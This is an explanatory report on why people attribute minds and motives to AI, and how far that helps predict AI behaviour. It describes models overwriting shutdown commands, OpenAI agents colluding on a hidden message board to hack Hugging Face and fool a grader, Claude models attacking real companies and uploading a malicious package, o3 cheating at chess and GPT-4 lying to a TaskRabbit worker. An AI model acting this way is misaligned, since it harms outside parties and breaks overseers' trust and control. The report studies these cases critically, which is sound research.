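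The evidence about memory is more limited. Memory might matter because recalling what someone said earlier looks like taking an interest in them, as in ELIZA's remark about the boyfriend. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) tested memory separately, but with language models playing the users. For two of the four models, memory increased how much mind the simulated users attributed to the assistant. This result may reflect how models imitate people more than how people respond to memory.

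Relevant replies are the hardest human-like feature to remove because a chatbot needs them to be useful. A company can sell a good assistant without a voice, a name or stored memories, but not one that ignores the question. Companies can choose how far to go beyond relevance, for example by making the chatbot match a user's mood or try to build a relationship. Researchers often test such features together. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* compares packages of human-like cues, so it can't isolate the effect of any one cue.

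### Knowing that nobody is there

Macrine mainly wants to explain why people might keep sensing an agent even when they are sure there isn't one. She argues that throughout human evolution, fluent and responsive conversation came only from living bodies that had to keep themselves alive and could be hurt, so the brain treats such conversation as very strong evidence of a living agent. Learning that a chatbot has no mind changes what a person says about it but doesn't affect this faster process. Similarly, in some visual illusions, two lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them the same length.

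Macrine's argument resembles the evolutionary one that Heyselaar's result is evidence against, but she limits it to systems that can sustain a fluent, responsive conversation, which a desktop tutor from 1994 could not do.

Macrine proposes a test in which people use two versions of one language model, one that only prints text and one that also has a voice and speaks in the first person. The researchers tell everyone that neither version has understanding or an inner life, and ask them to confirm this. They then measure behaviour during the conversation, such as how quickly people correct or excuse a mistake, how much they disclose and whether they follow advice. Macrine predicts that people will describe the two versions in the same way but respond more socially to the one with a voice. Her hypothesis would be weakened if behaviour followed people's stated beliefs or did not differ between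 the versions. Evidence that people see less agency in chatbots during conversation after long use, or that more fluent systems produce no stronger response, would also count against it.

Nobody has yet reported the results of this test, and the existing evidence is mixed. Macrine cites Colombatto and Fleming's survey in support, but most of their respondents said that ChatGPT might be conscious, so they were not people who knew it had no mind. People can also know that something is a program and still believe it has a mind. Reinecke cites the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who knew that LaMDA was a language model and became convinced that it was sentient.

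An experiment on AI systems that try to build relationships comes closer to what Macrine describes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that a month of contact with such a system raised people's impression that AI is conscious by 11.01 percentage points. As Macrine would expect, their belief that it really is conscious rose less, by 4.93 points, and most still believed that it was not.

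Chen and colleagues' follow-up points the other way. In August 2025 they surveyed 604 new people about ten of the capacities. The companion video had much the same effect as before, but average ratings for cognitive capacities had fallen from 5.58 to 5.22 in nine months, while language models were improving. This doesn't refute Macrine, because the ratings measure considered opinions rather than reactions during a conversation. A similar fall in those reactions would seriously weaken her case.

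*Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that research on whether people see AI as conscious has relied entirely on self-reports, and that people's explicit beliefs can differ from their other attitudes. In the follow-up by Chen and colleagues, people also answered factual questions with a language model's answers to help them. Those who had watched the companion video agreed with the model 76.6% of the time, compared with 75.8% for those who had watched no video, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The video changed what people said about language models but had little effect on whether they accepted the model's answers.

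One of Day's users showed the opposite pattern. He knew that the chatbot was an AI, but he stopped teasing it with absurd messages because "it felt like I was being mean to someone". His guilt doesn't prove that he secretly believed Day could suffer, since people also cry over characters in novels. Behaviour is better evidence that someone perceives a motive when it depends on what that motive is. If people told a chatbot less about their finances once they suspected that it wanted to sell them something, they would be acting on a view of its intentions, whatever they said about its mind.

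## Whether describing AI by its motives predicts what it does

Treating a chatbot as having intentions may be self-deception, but it may also be a good way to predict what the chatbot will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we can often predict a system well by assuming it has beliefs and desires, whatever it is made of. How well this works for AI is partly an empirical question, and a series of experiments and a serious security incident in July 2026 provide some evidence.

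### Three ways to predict a chess program

In 1971 Dennett used a chess-playing computer to distinguish three strategies of prediction. In the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the electrical state of every component. In principle this predicts everything the computer does, including how it responds to physical damage, but nobody could finish the calculation before the end of the game. In the design stance, the observer reads the program and assumes that it works as its programmers intended. This is much quicker, but it requires the code and gives wrong predictions if the machine has a fault. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the computer as knowing the rules, wanting to win and choosing its moves sensibly. An opponent who has never seen the code can therefore predict that the computer will move its queen out of danger.

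The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) also argues, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, that "Stockfish is trying to protect its king" explains a move by Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, better than "Stockfish is multiplying numbers" does, although both are true.

Dennett thought that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it has them reliably predicts its behaviour. Freire and colleagues accept that language models invite such descriptions, but warn against taking this as evidence that the models really have intentions. Philosophers dispute even whether a model intends to communicate. Montemayor argued that GPT-3 did not, because it had no goals or motivations for communicating, while Attah replied that language models may have such intentions in a weak sense. Dennett's test doesn't require a lasting motive, so successful prediction is evidence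 of one but not proof.

The intentional stance is also easy to misuse, because one can invent a desire to fit almost any behaviour. Dennett imagined a lectern that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern will stay where it is, but anyone who knows that furniture doesn't move by itself could predict the same thing.

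A claimed motive should therefore predict what a system does in new conditions, and do so better than a simpler explanation. Suppose that a chess program plays the opening very well. It might be searching for winning moves, or it might be copying moves from a book of famous games. Both explanations fit the openings in the book, so the observer shuffles the pieces into a starting position that no book contains. Suppose the first explanation gives the program an 80% chance of finding the best move in such a position, and the second gives it a 5% chance. If it finds the best move in three positions out of three, the probabilities of that result are

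searching for a win: 0.8³ = 0.512

copying from a book: 0.05³ = 0.000125

The result is about 4,100 times more probable if the program is searching for a win. The comparison works only if the observer commits to the percentages in advance. An observer hasn't predicted anything if they say the program wants to win and then explain each bad move by saying it wanted to lose that time.

### Models that blocked their own shutdown

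In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported an experiment in which language models seemed to protect themselves. As *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes it, Palisade gave the models a series of maths problems and asked them partway through to shut themselves down. The models sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when explicitly instructed not to.

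A wish to survive would explain this, but so would two more mundane explanations. A model instructed both to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown might misjudge which instruction mattered more. Or it might judge this correctly and still put the problems first because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks. The three explanations lead to different predictions about what the model would do if researchers changed the conditions.

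| Explanation | If the instructions clearly put shutdown first | If no problems are left to solve |
|---|---|---|
| The model misjudges ambiguous instructions | It shuts down | It shuts down |
| The model pursues the task | It may still resist | It shuts down |
| The model wants to keep running for its own sake | It resists | It resists |

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind investigated the first two possibilities. They found that much of the behaviour came from ambiguous instructions and incentives to complete the task, according to *Position*, a paper on standards of evidence in this field (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026). Gupta and colleagues conclude that the experiments do not yet distinguish self-preservation from these alternatives.

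This is a good reason to stop citing the experiment as evidence that AI wants to live, but it is only partly reassuring. A model that blocks its shutdown to finish maths problems is behaving much like the chess robot Omohundro imagined, which would resist being unplugged even though it had no wish to live. The ambiguity is also a practical problem, since people often give unclear and conflicting instructions. But the explanations call for different remedies, because clearer instructions can fix a misunderstanding, though they would do little to stop a system that understood them and preferred to carry on.

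### Chimpanzees and scheming machines

The shutdown experiments belong to a wider body of research on "scheming", which Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. They think scheming by future systems is possible and worth worrying about, but they complain that the research repeats the mistakes of an earlier attempt to find human abilities in something that isn't human.

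In the 1960s and 1970s several teams tried to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. The researchers, some of whom were raising the animals like children, collected such moments and took them as evidence of language. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and the trainers, and found that they had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's 16-sign "sentence" was a jumble of repeated demands for an orange. He may have learned only that he would eventually get food if he kept signing.

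Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on AI. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied to the worker by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and operated the site for the model.

They also criticise studies that lack a proper comparison. In one study of cheating at chess, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games, which they accept as cheating. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when it might equally well have played a bad move. Another study warned that models might hide their abilities from evaluators, but its models were following instructions to give wrong answers to dangerous questions.

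A frightening story can also make an ordinary result look sinister. Suppose researchers tell a model to recommend one dessert but also tell it that another is better, and the model wavers between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that many experiments on scheming have the same structure, with shutdown or sabotage in place of the desserts. They compare the model to an actor playing a gangster, whose convincing performance, even if improvised, doesn't show a willingness to hurt people offstage.

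Gupta and colleagues share many of these concerns and tested one of them. They applied two published "probes", simple programs designed to detect deception from a model's internal activity, to honest text such as sarcasm or a translation of somebody else's lie. The probes often classified this text as deceptive. They seem to respond partly to the subject or tone of a text, and not to an intention to deceive.

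One reply to such demands for stronger evidence is that waiting for proof can be dangerous. Casper and colleagues point out that calls for more evidence delayed the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels long after the harm was apparent. Another reply is that researchers need words such as "deception" to know what to look for and to explain risks to the public. Exploratory studies can also be useful before anyone knows which controls matter.

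Gupta and colleagues answer that different claims need different evidence. A record of what a model did under stated conditions can justify monitoring the model. Evidence that the behaviour reliably causes harm in realistic settings strengthens the case for restricting the model's use. Supporting a claim about why the model did it requires an intervention, such as changing the incentives and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Changing o3's beliefs, which exposed its reward-seeking, was one such intervention.

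The comparison with an actor is fair, but a model with real tools can do damage even while playing a role. In the summer of 2026, several AI systems reached real companies during exercises that were supposed to be closed. Researchers can also test whether a model would behave differently outside a story.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began testing agents on ExploitGym, a computer security benchmark. Each agent received a program with a known flaw and had to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them isolated from one another. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are, by accident, impossible to complete in the intended way.

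The most detailed account of the agents' reasons comes from two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on an improvised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

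Many agents started looking for ways to cheat when they concluded that their task was impossible. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had also read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained the flag the wrong way. They therefore spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and some hoped that Hugging Face had information about how it worked.

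OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. This strongly supports the intentional stance. Someone who knew only which actions would earn a good score would have predicted that the agents would submit their flags and stop. Predicting what they actually did requires knowing what they believed about the grader, including that the belief was false.

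Wijk and colleagues studied 100 agents that joined the attack in the hour when the most agents joined. They used an AI system to classify the reasons these agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
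| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The classifier labeled understanding or reaching the scorer as the main reason about 60% of these agents joined the attack. Many had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined in the hope of finding something useful.

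The agents also knew they were doing something wrong. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period quickly joined in.

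A few agents held back. One decided that another agent was acting maliciously and that it should not get involved. Another avoided steps that might have disrupted Hugging Face's machines, but it kept using stolen access. A third asked the board for permission to email a researcher and request a private dataset. Another agent vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed. The agent that objected was apparently the one that had found the first way into Hugging Face's systems. No agent warned a human, and a search of roughly 1,300 transcripts found only three to six in which an agent considered doing so.

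These findings have important weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. They did not have time to check its classification of motives in detail. They saw that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They also could not run the research model that made up most of the attackers, so they could not test how changing its beliefs would affect its behaviour. In a PDF version of the report, Wijk and colleagues add that they took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. They also acknowledge that wanting companies to remain willing to invite outside investigators affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

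The main facts come from the agents' records of what they did, which show that they worked for days on a check that didn't exist. The count of 21 agents that wanted to help their peers is much less secure, because it depends on how a classifier labelled the agents' reasons.

### When a model's stated belief fails the test

Anthropic's account of its own incidents shows how misleading a model's written reasons can be. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. The models were told that there was no internet access, but the outside firm's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. Anthropic first described the cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had often written that they were in a simulation.

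In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation in an assessment that also disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

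If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought nothing was real, evidence that its surroundings were real should have stopped it. Anthropic tested this by restarting the model from points in the transcript and editing what it saw. As the evidence became clearer, the model admitted more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual results from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

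Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the exercise covered that company because it shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Its stated belief therefore passes the test that Mythos 5's failed, though Anthropic still judged the model reckless for hardly ever questioning the assumption.

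An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped its attack when it discovered the mistake. When Anthropic reran the episode, the model continued the attack in most of the new runs. The original transcript, in which the model seemed sincere in its belief and quite concerned for outsiders, had on its own given too good an impression of the model's character.

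These experiments also bear on the comparison with an actor, because Mythos 5 continued what was supposed to be an exercise despite strong hints that it had spilled into the real world. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when that could lead to harm. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt at concealment. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know what they would do to a real company.

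### Indifference, loyalty or no motive

One of several competing explanations of the Hugging Face attack is that the agents were indifferent to outsiders and saw Hugging Face only as a possible source of information. This predicts that they would use the company's systems while there was something to gain and then lose interest, whereas a hostile group would have kept doing damage. One of the main coordinators did seem to lose interest once its helpers found no link between Hugging Face and the programs they were trying to attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, probably because something outside had shut them down, so the wider decline in activity is poor evidence either way.

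Complete indifference does not fit the behaviour of the agents that held back. An optimiser that gave outsiders no weight would veto an email to a researcher only if it thought the email might backfire. A small positive weight, like the 0.01 on the garden, fits the evidence better, since it would affect a few choices but rarely outweigh the task. The restraint might also come from rules learned in training, such as a rule against manipulating people, without any concern for the people themselves. The transcripts don't show which explanation is correct.

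Another explanation is that the agents were loyal to their group, much as people are. They shared discoveries that did not improve their own scores, and passed on their notes when their time was running out. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own task. One agent promised to join such an experiment, then tried to put it off. Another urged it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds", and the first agent apparently gave in, citing fairness.

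Goedecke thinks the human comparison is most useful here. Someone who regards AI agents as broadly human-like would expect cooperation, leaders and followers, and the occasional refusal, while someone who regards them only as programs needs a new explanation for each. He adds that people who saw AI as human-like were discussing self-sacrificing AI agents as early as 2009.

But many of the volunteers thought they had little left to lose, because they had seen the flag and expected the imagined grader to disqualify them. One reasoned that its utility was "maybe already near zero". A better test of loyalty is an agent that still had something to lose, such as the one that first proposed a risky way of sending the group information about the scorer. It prepared to try a version of this, but minutes before submitting its answer, it decided that the risk to its own task was too great and cancelled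 the attempt. That is only one agent, and it also thought that the group would learn little. An OpenAI researcher also noted that the company had trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so the agents may have treated requests on the board as instructions.

Loyalty also isn't needed to explain the break-in. In each of Anthropic's incidents, a model working alone, with no group to be loyal to, attacked outsiders in pursuit of a task. The companies' models differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that loyalty is a better explanation for how the OpenAI agents cooperated than for why they were willing to attack Hugging Face.

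The human comparison also leads to some poor predictions. One might expect that among 700 people who knew they were taking part in a crime, somebody would tell the authorities. *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what 'AI wants' means*, by the programmer Kolen Cheung, distinguishes weak anthropomorphism, which uses human likeness to predict what an AI does, from strong anthropomorphism, which treats it as human in every respect. Somebody who relied on the strong version would have expected the agents to give up, because a person would not go to such lengths over a test.

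The remaining account is that the agents had no motives at all. Fernández-Macías (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work*, argues that real agency means originating one's own goals, and that the agents only served the goal they had been given. He calls this "obedience, not rebellion". He is right that none of them seems to have been trying to win its freedom. But "obedience" isn't quite right either, because the instructions told the agents to use one specified flaw, and they went to great trouble to get around that rule in pursuit of the task's score.

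A simpler version of this account explains the behaviour as habit. OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and doing so probably helped them score well, so training may have strengthened the behaviour without giving them any further aim. Habit could well explain why they took to the message board so quickly. It explains less well why they changed plans whenever they learned something new about the grader, or why they abandoned lines of work that couldn't affect their scores. To explain those facts, the habit would have to be something like "do whatever seems likely to get a pass", and a disposition that flexible is very close to a motive.

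The best prediction therefore seems to come from assuming that the agents have a strong drive to pass the test, are ready to work with other agents, and give little weight to anyone outside. Researchers could test the first assumption by rerunning some of the agents and convincing them that nobody would read their transcripts. The agents should then submit their flags and leave Hugging Face alone. If they attacked anyway, the explanation would be wrong, or at least incomplete. Nobody has reported such an experiment.

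### The argument over "civilizations"

Most people learned about the attack from popular accounts rather than a technical report. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) retold the story in what he called plain English in *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. In his version, three secret AI civilizations rose and fell inside OpenAI. He compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great, and wrote that the agents became "giddy with excitement" when they discovered one another.

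The neuroscientist Anil Seth called Dwarkesh Patel's essay dangerously misleading. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, endorsed Seth's argument and reprinted the core of it in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026). Seth wrote that the agents do not experience, think, assume or want anything, and that they follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". He worried that Patel's language would distract people from OpenAI's poor security, lead them to misunderstand why the agents acted as they did, and encourage calls for AI rights. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, had already asked researchers to avoid loaded terms such as "suicide" when describing an agent shutting down.

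Seth's objection combines the claim that the agents feel nothing with the claim that describing them by what they believe and want gives a false picture of why they acted. These claims need different evidence, and some of Patel's phrases are open to only one of the two objections.

| Patel's description | What it claims | What the investigation found |
|---|---|---|
| The failed attempts probably felt like a week of banging their heads against a wall | A feeling | Nothing that could settle it |
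| The agents assumed that a grader would check for cheating | A belief that affected behaviour | Days of work on defeating a check that didn't exist |
| The agents were giddy with excitement | A feeling, and perhaps a functional emotion | Exclamations in their reasoning, such as "OH MY GOD!" |
| The agents formed civilizations | A likeness to human societies | Leaders, shared rules and a division of labour, over a few days |

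Seth has the stronger case on the first description, because Patel was guessing at an experience and nothing in the transcripts shows that the agents had one. The exclamations are not much better evidence. Tone is an unreliable guide even to a model's functional emotions, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed when it wrote calmly while "desperate".

Seth's case is weaker on the second description. The agents' path depended on a paper they had read and misapplied, whereas water's path doesn't depend on information about the valley below. Someone who refused to say that the agents "assumed" anything would probably need a longer phrase that meant the same. Seth could reasonably reply that "assume" suggests a conscious mind to most readers, but that objection is to the word's associations, not to the prediction.

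The mathematician Timothy Gowers avoids the difficulty by defining his terms. As Cheung reports, Gowers says that an AI wants something if it shows "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims" that come from its training. He explicitly leaves out felt urges. By this definition he thinks it basically certain that AI has wants. That is only the first step in his reasoning about whether AI might wipe out humanity, which he breaks into three probabilities:

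P(extinction) = P(AI has wants) × P(it wants to kill us, if it has wants) × P(it can, if it wants to)

Someone can accept the first step without assigning a high probability to the other two. The agents in the Hugging Face case plainly had wants in Gowers's sense, but there is no sign that they wanted to kill anybody.

Other writers think that too little anthropomorphism is the greater danger. Henry Shevlin, also a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that people who think of these systems as mere tools will expect them to be more inert, passive and stupid than they are. This mistake is called mechanomorphism, and it may have weakened OpenAI's precautions. According to Patel, staff noticed in early July that agents had exploited the software they later used as a message board, and repaired it, but did not realise that the agents had been using it to talk to each other. Someone who expected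 agents to cooperate might have looked for the messages.

Goedecke takes no firm position on whether the agents are conscious, because he thinks nobody knows whether an artificial mind could be. He compares them to Hamlet, who feels nothing because he is words on a page, but who can still reasonably be said to want justice. Critics quoted by Gizmodo complain that such language takes the blame off the people at OpenAI. Goedecke replies that if a group of overenthusiastic interns had carried out the attack, OpenAI would still have been responsible.

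In *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (*Nosian Magazine*, 3 September 2026), Kate Hurley found that the split over whether to treat AI as something like a person didn't follow company culture. The writer Jon Stokes had suggested that it did, with Google's staff treating AI as a normal technology and Anthropic's treating it as something like a person. But Kasirzadeh and Shevlin disagree although both work at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, Sam Altman insists that the technology is a tool, while a researcher known online as Roon thinks that imagining "guys living in computers" prepares people better for the future. Anthropic was a partial exception, since its researchers seemed mostly to agree with one another.

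Hurley describes the difference as one of temperament, but some of it comes from the mistakes each side fears. Kasirzadeh worries about claims that go beyond the evidence, and the word "suicide" does suggest much that nobody has shown. Shevlin worries about failing to foresee what capable agents will do. A security team could take both warnings seriously by planning for agents that cooperate, hide evidence and exploit any opening, while leaving open whether they feel anything.

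## What people expect AI to want

Researchers who disagree about what AI agents want can use transcripts as evidence. Most other people rely on films, news reports and their own conversations with chatbots, which offer two conflicting pictures of AI. In one, a machine has human ambitions and will fight for freedom or power once it is clever enough. In the other, it calculates and feels nothing. The same person may hold both views, laughing at a chatbot's apology because machines have no feelings but worrying that a future machine will resent taking orders.

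### Rebels, and a machine that lost interest

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Bender (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the play's robots are artificial living things, not metal machines. A factory makes them without feelings because that makes them cheaper workers. A visitor, Helena, pities them and persuades one of the scientists to make some of them more like people. The altered robots come to hate their masters, and the revolt that follows kills almost everyone. The play therefore fits both the expectation that AI will feel nothing and the expectation that it will hate people, and its robots become dangerous when they gain feelings.

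*The Terminator* (1984) also combines the two. Skynet, a military computer network, decides that all people are a threat to it and sets out to exterminate them. Another character warns the heroine that the robot Skynet has sent to kill her feels no pity, remorse or fear. Viewers could conclude that machines want to rule the world, that they feel nothing, or both.

In *Golem XIV* (1981), by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem, the American military builds a series of supercomputers to plan its strategy, but Golem XIV has no interest in military supremacy and refuses to cooperate, even under threat of being dismantled. Scientists take it over, and it lectures them on evolution and the limits of the human mind before falling silent. Golem XIV has preferences, since it would rather think than plan wars, but it is interested in people mainly as a subject for its lectures. It is harmless partly because,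 unlike the land optimiser, it doesn't need anything that people have.

In 2019 Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal of the University of Cambridge published an analysis of roughly 300 fiction and non-fiction works about imagined intelligent machines. They found four common hopes and matched each with a fear.

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI lets people live much longer | Inhumanity: people stop being human in the process |
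| Ease: AI frees people from work | Obsolescence: nobody needs people any more |
| Gratification: AI provides pleasure and company | Alienation: people prefer machines to one another |
| Dominance: AI gives its owners power and security | Uprising: AI turns against its owners |

Cave and Dihal argued that a hope turns into its matching fear when people lose control of the technology. Of these fears, only an uprising requires a machine that acts against its owners. A perfectly obedient machine could still put everyone out of work, for example.

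With Kate Coughlan, they put these eight stories to a nationally representative sample of 1,078 people in Britain. Only two, about an easier life and a longer life, made people more excited than concerned. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots. Many felt unable to influence how AI developed, and some blamed the power of companies and governments, so part of their anxiety was about other people. The survey predates ChatGPT, and it measured how people felt about each story, not what they thought a machine would want.

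These studies don't show that fiction causes people's fears. Writers may invent rebellious machines because they and their audiences already find rebellion easy to imagine, just as Heider and Simmel's viewers readily saw a triangle as a bully. A rebellion also makes a more dramatic film than a computer that stops answering.

### A lie, a job advertisement and a drone

News stories are about real machines, but they can change a good deal in the retelling. The historian Yuval Noah Harari helped popularize the test in which GPT-4 lied to a worker from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. As Amanda Gefter recounts in *Quanta Magazine*, he described it on the talk show *Morning Joe* in the autumn of 2024, and again on *The Daily Show* and in *The New York Times*. In his version, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on captchas, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 couldn't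 solve them, so it asked a TaskRabbit worker for help. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment, and the worker believed it. Harari concluded that AI could already manipulate people, and one of the hosts called the example terrifying.

ARC Evals, which ran the test and later became METR, published its account in *The TaskRabbit example*. The account differs from Harari's version in several ways.

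| Harari's version | The test record |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 was taking a test of solving captchas | The prompt told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve captchas and that its task was to hire a human |
| GPT-4 went to a site where it could hire people | The prompt supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name, a debit card and $250 |
| GPT-4 asked the worker to solve a captcha | GPT-4 hired the worker to open an account with a captcha-solving service, and a researcher later suggested asking for more help |
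| GPT-4 lied about its eyesight | GPT-4 did lie, and nobody suggested the lie |
| The worker was fooled and solved the puzzle | The worker sent an answer, but the captcha expired before GPT-4 could use it |

GPT-4 had no web browser. It wrote commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and typed back what was on the screen. The worker opened the account, but GPT-4 got another captcha when it tried to log in. It proposed giving the puzzle to another copy of itself, which would have failed too. The researcher replaced this step with a new one, noting that the worker knew how to solve captchas. GPT-4 then went back to the worker, who solved one puzzle. The site then showed a second one, but before GPT-4 had sent it, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was talking to a robot.

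On its own, GPT-4 then wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", decided to make up an excuse, and claimed to have trouble seeing the images. Afterwards it gave the worker five stars and a 10% tip.

Gefter called Harari's version "wildly misleading" and concluded that today's AI systems show no evidence of having developed their own goals or desires, and that stories suggesting otherwise are closer to marketing copy. She is right that GPT-4 didn't come up with the plan. The researchers wanted to explore abilities slightly beyond those of existing models, so they helped when the model got stuck for seemingly trivial reasons. They had also cast it as a person named Mary Brown. But the lie still matters, because GPT-4 deceived a stranger when honesty might have delayed its task. This is weak evidence of a wish to manipulate people and better evidence that the model gave little weight to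 being honest with the worker.

Gefter was writing in April 2026, three months before the attack on Hugging Face. In that attack, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company without anyone suggesting it, though they too were pursuing a score on an assigned task. Her claim about goals could therefore still be true, but it is now much less comforting.

Some of Harari's errors came from earlier accounts. Joseph Cox of *Vice* quoted OpenAI's original short description of the test, which ends with the human providing the results, so a reader would naturally assume that the trick had worked. ARC Evals released its fuller account after the exchange had attracted more attention than the researchers expected, and by then the short version was well known.

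Another popular story described a test that never took place. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, Doctorow (2023) recounts how an American colonel, Tucker Hamilton, told a conference about a simulation in which an AI drone had orders to destroy enemy targets but also had to obey its operator, who sometimes told it not to fire. In Hamilton's account, the drone resolved the conflict by killing the operator. News outlets around the world repeated the story before Hamilton admitted that he had misspoken and it was a thought experiment. Doctorow notes that the correction received much less attention.

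The drone story is a reasonable illustration of Omohundro's argument if treated as a thought experiment. A drone that scored points only for destroying targets could score more by removing anyone who stopped it, without hating them. But a reader who hears that a drone "turned on" its operator is likely to picture a mutiny.

### Mental verbs in the news

Researchers have tried to measure how often writing about AI describes it in human terms. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) compared a year of research paper summaries from a leading conference on language technology with news articles from the same period. Some anthropomorphic description appeared in 74% of the summaries and 88% of the news articles. The researchers then trained a program to rate older summaries and found that such language had increased over time at every conference and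 journal they examined.

Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied verbs such as "learns" in news from around the world. According to News From The States, they were surprised to find that writers didn't typically describe AI in human terms, and that even a humanising verb didn't always present the technology as a person in context. "The system needs more data", for example, doesn't imply desire any more than "the car needs petrol" does. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* covers 18,032 articles that 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East published between 2022 and 2024. Some of these articles described AI as having a mind, but such descriptions weren't dominant, and they varied more between outlets than between regions.

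These findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because 88% is a share of articles and not of sentences. Suppose that an article contains 30 sentences about AI and that each has a 7% chance of describing it in human terms. If the sentences are independent, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.93³⁰ ≈ 0.89

An article can count as anthropomorphic even if only two of its 30 sentences use human terms. Such counts also treat all human terms alike, even though "the model learns" has become ordinary technical language and "the model plotted its escape" implies a motive.

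In September 2026, after a summer of security incidents, the Associated Press warned journalists that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand". It advised them to explain what a system does, how well it works, who built it and whom it could affect. Anika Collier Navaroli endorsed the warning in October in her Columbia Journalism Review column, *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*. Her main concern is that describing AI in human terms lets companies avoid responsibility for flaws that people designed into their systems. In November, Davis's *AI needs a new vocabulary* added that describing AI as having intentions and emotions can exaggerate the threat it poses.

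The practical part of this advice would have improved the TaskRabbit story. A reporter might have written that researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person under a false name, and that it produced a false claim about its eyesight when the worker asked whether it was a robot. This wording includes the researchers' role and still reports the lie.

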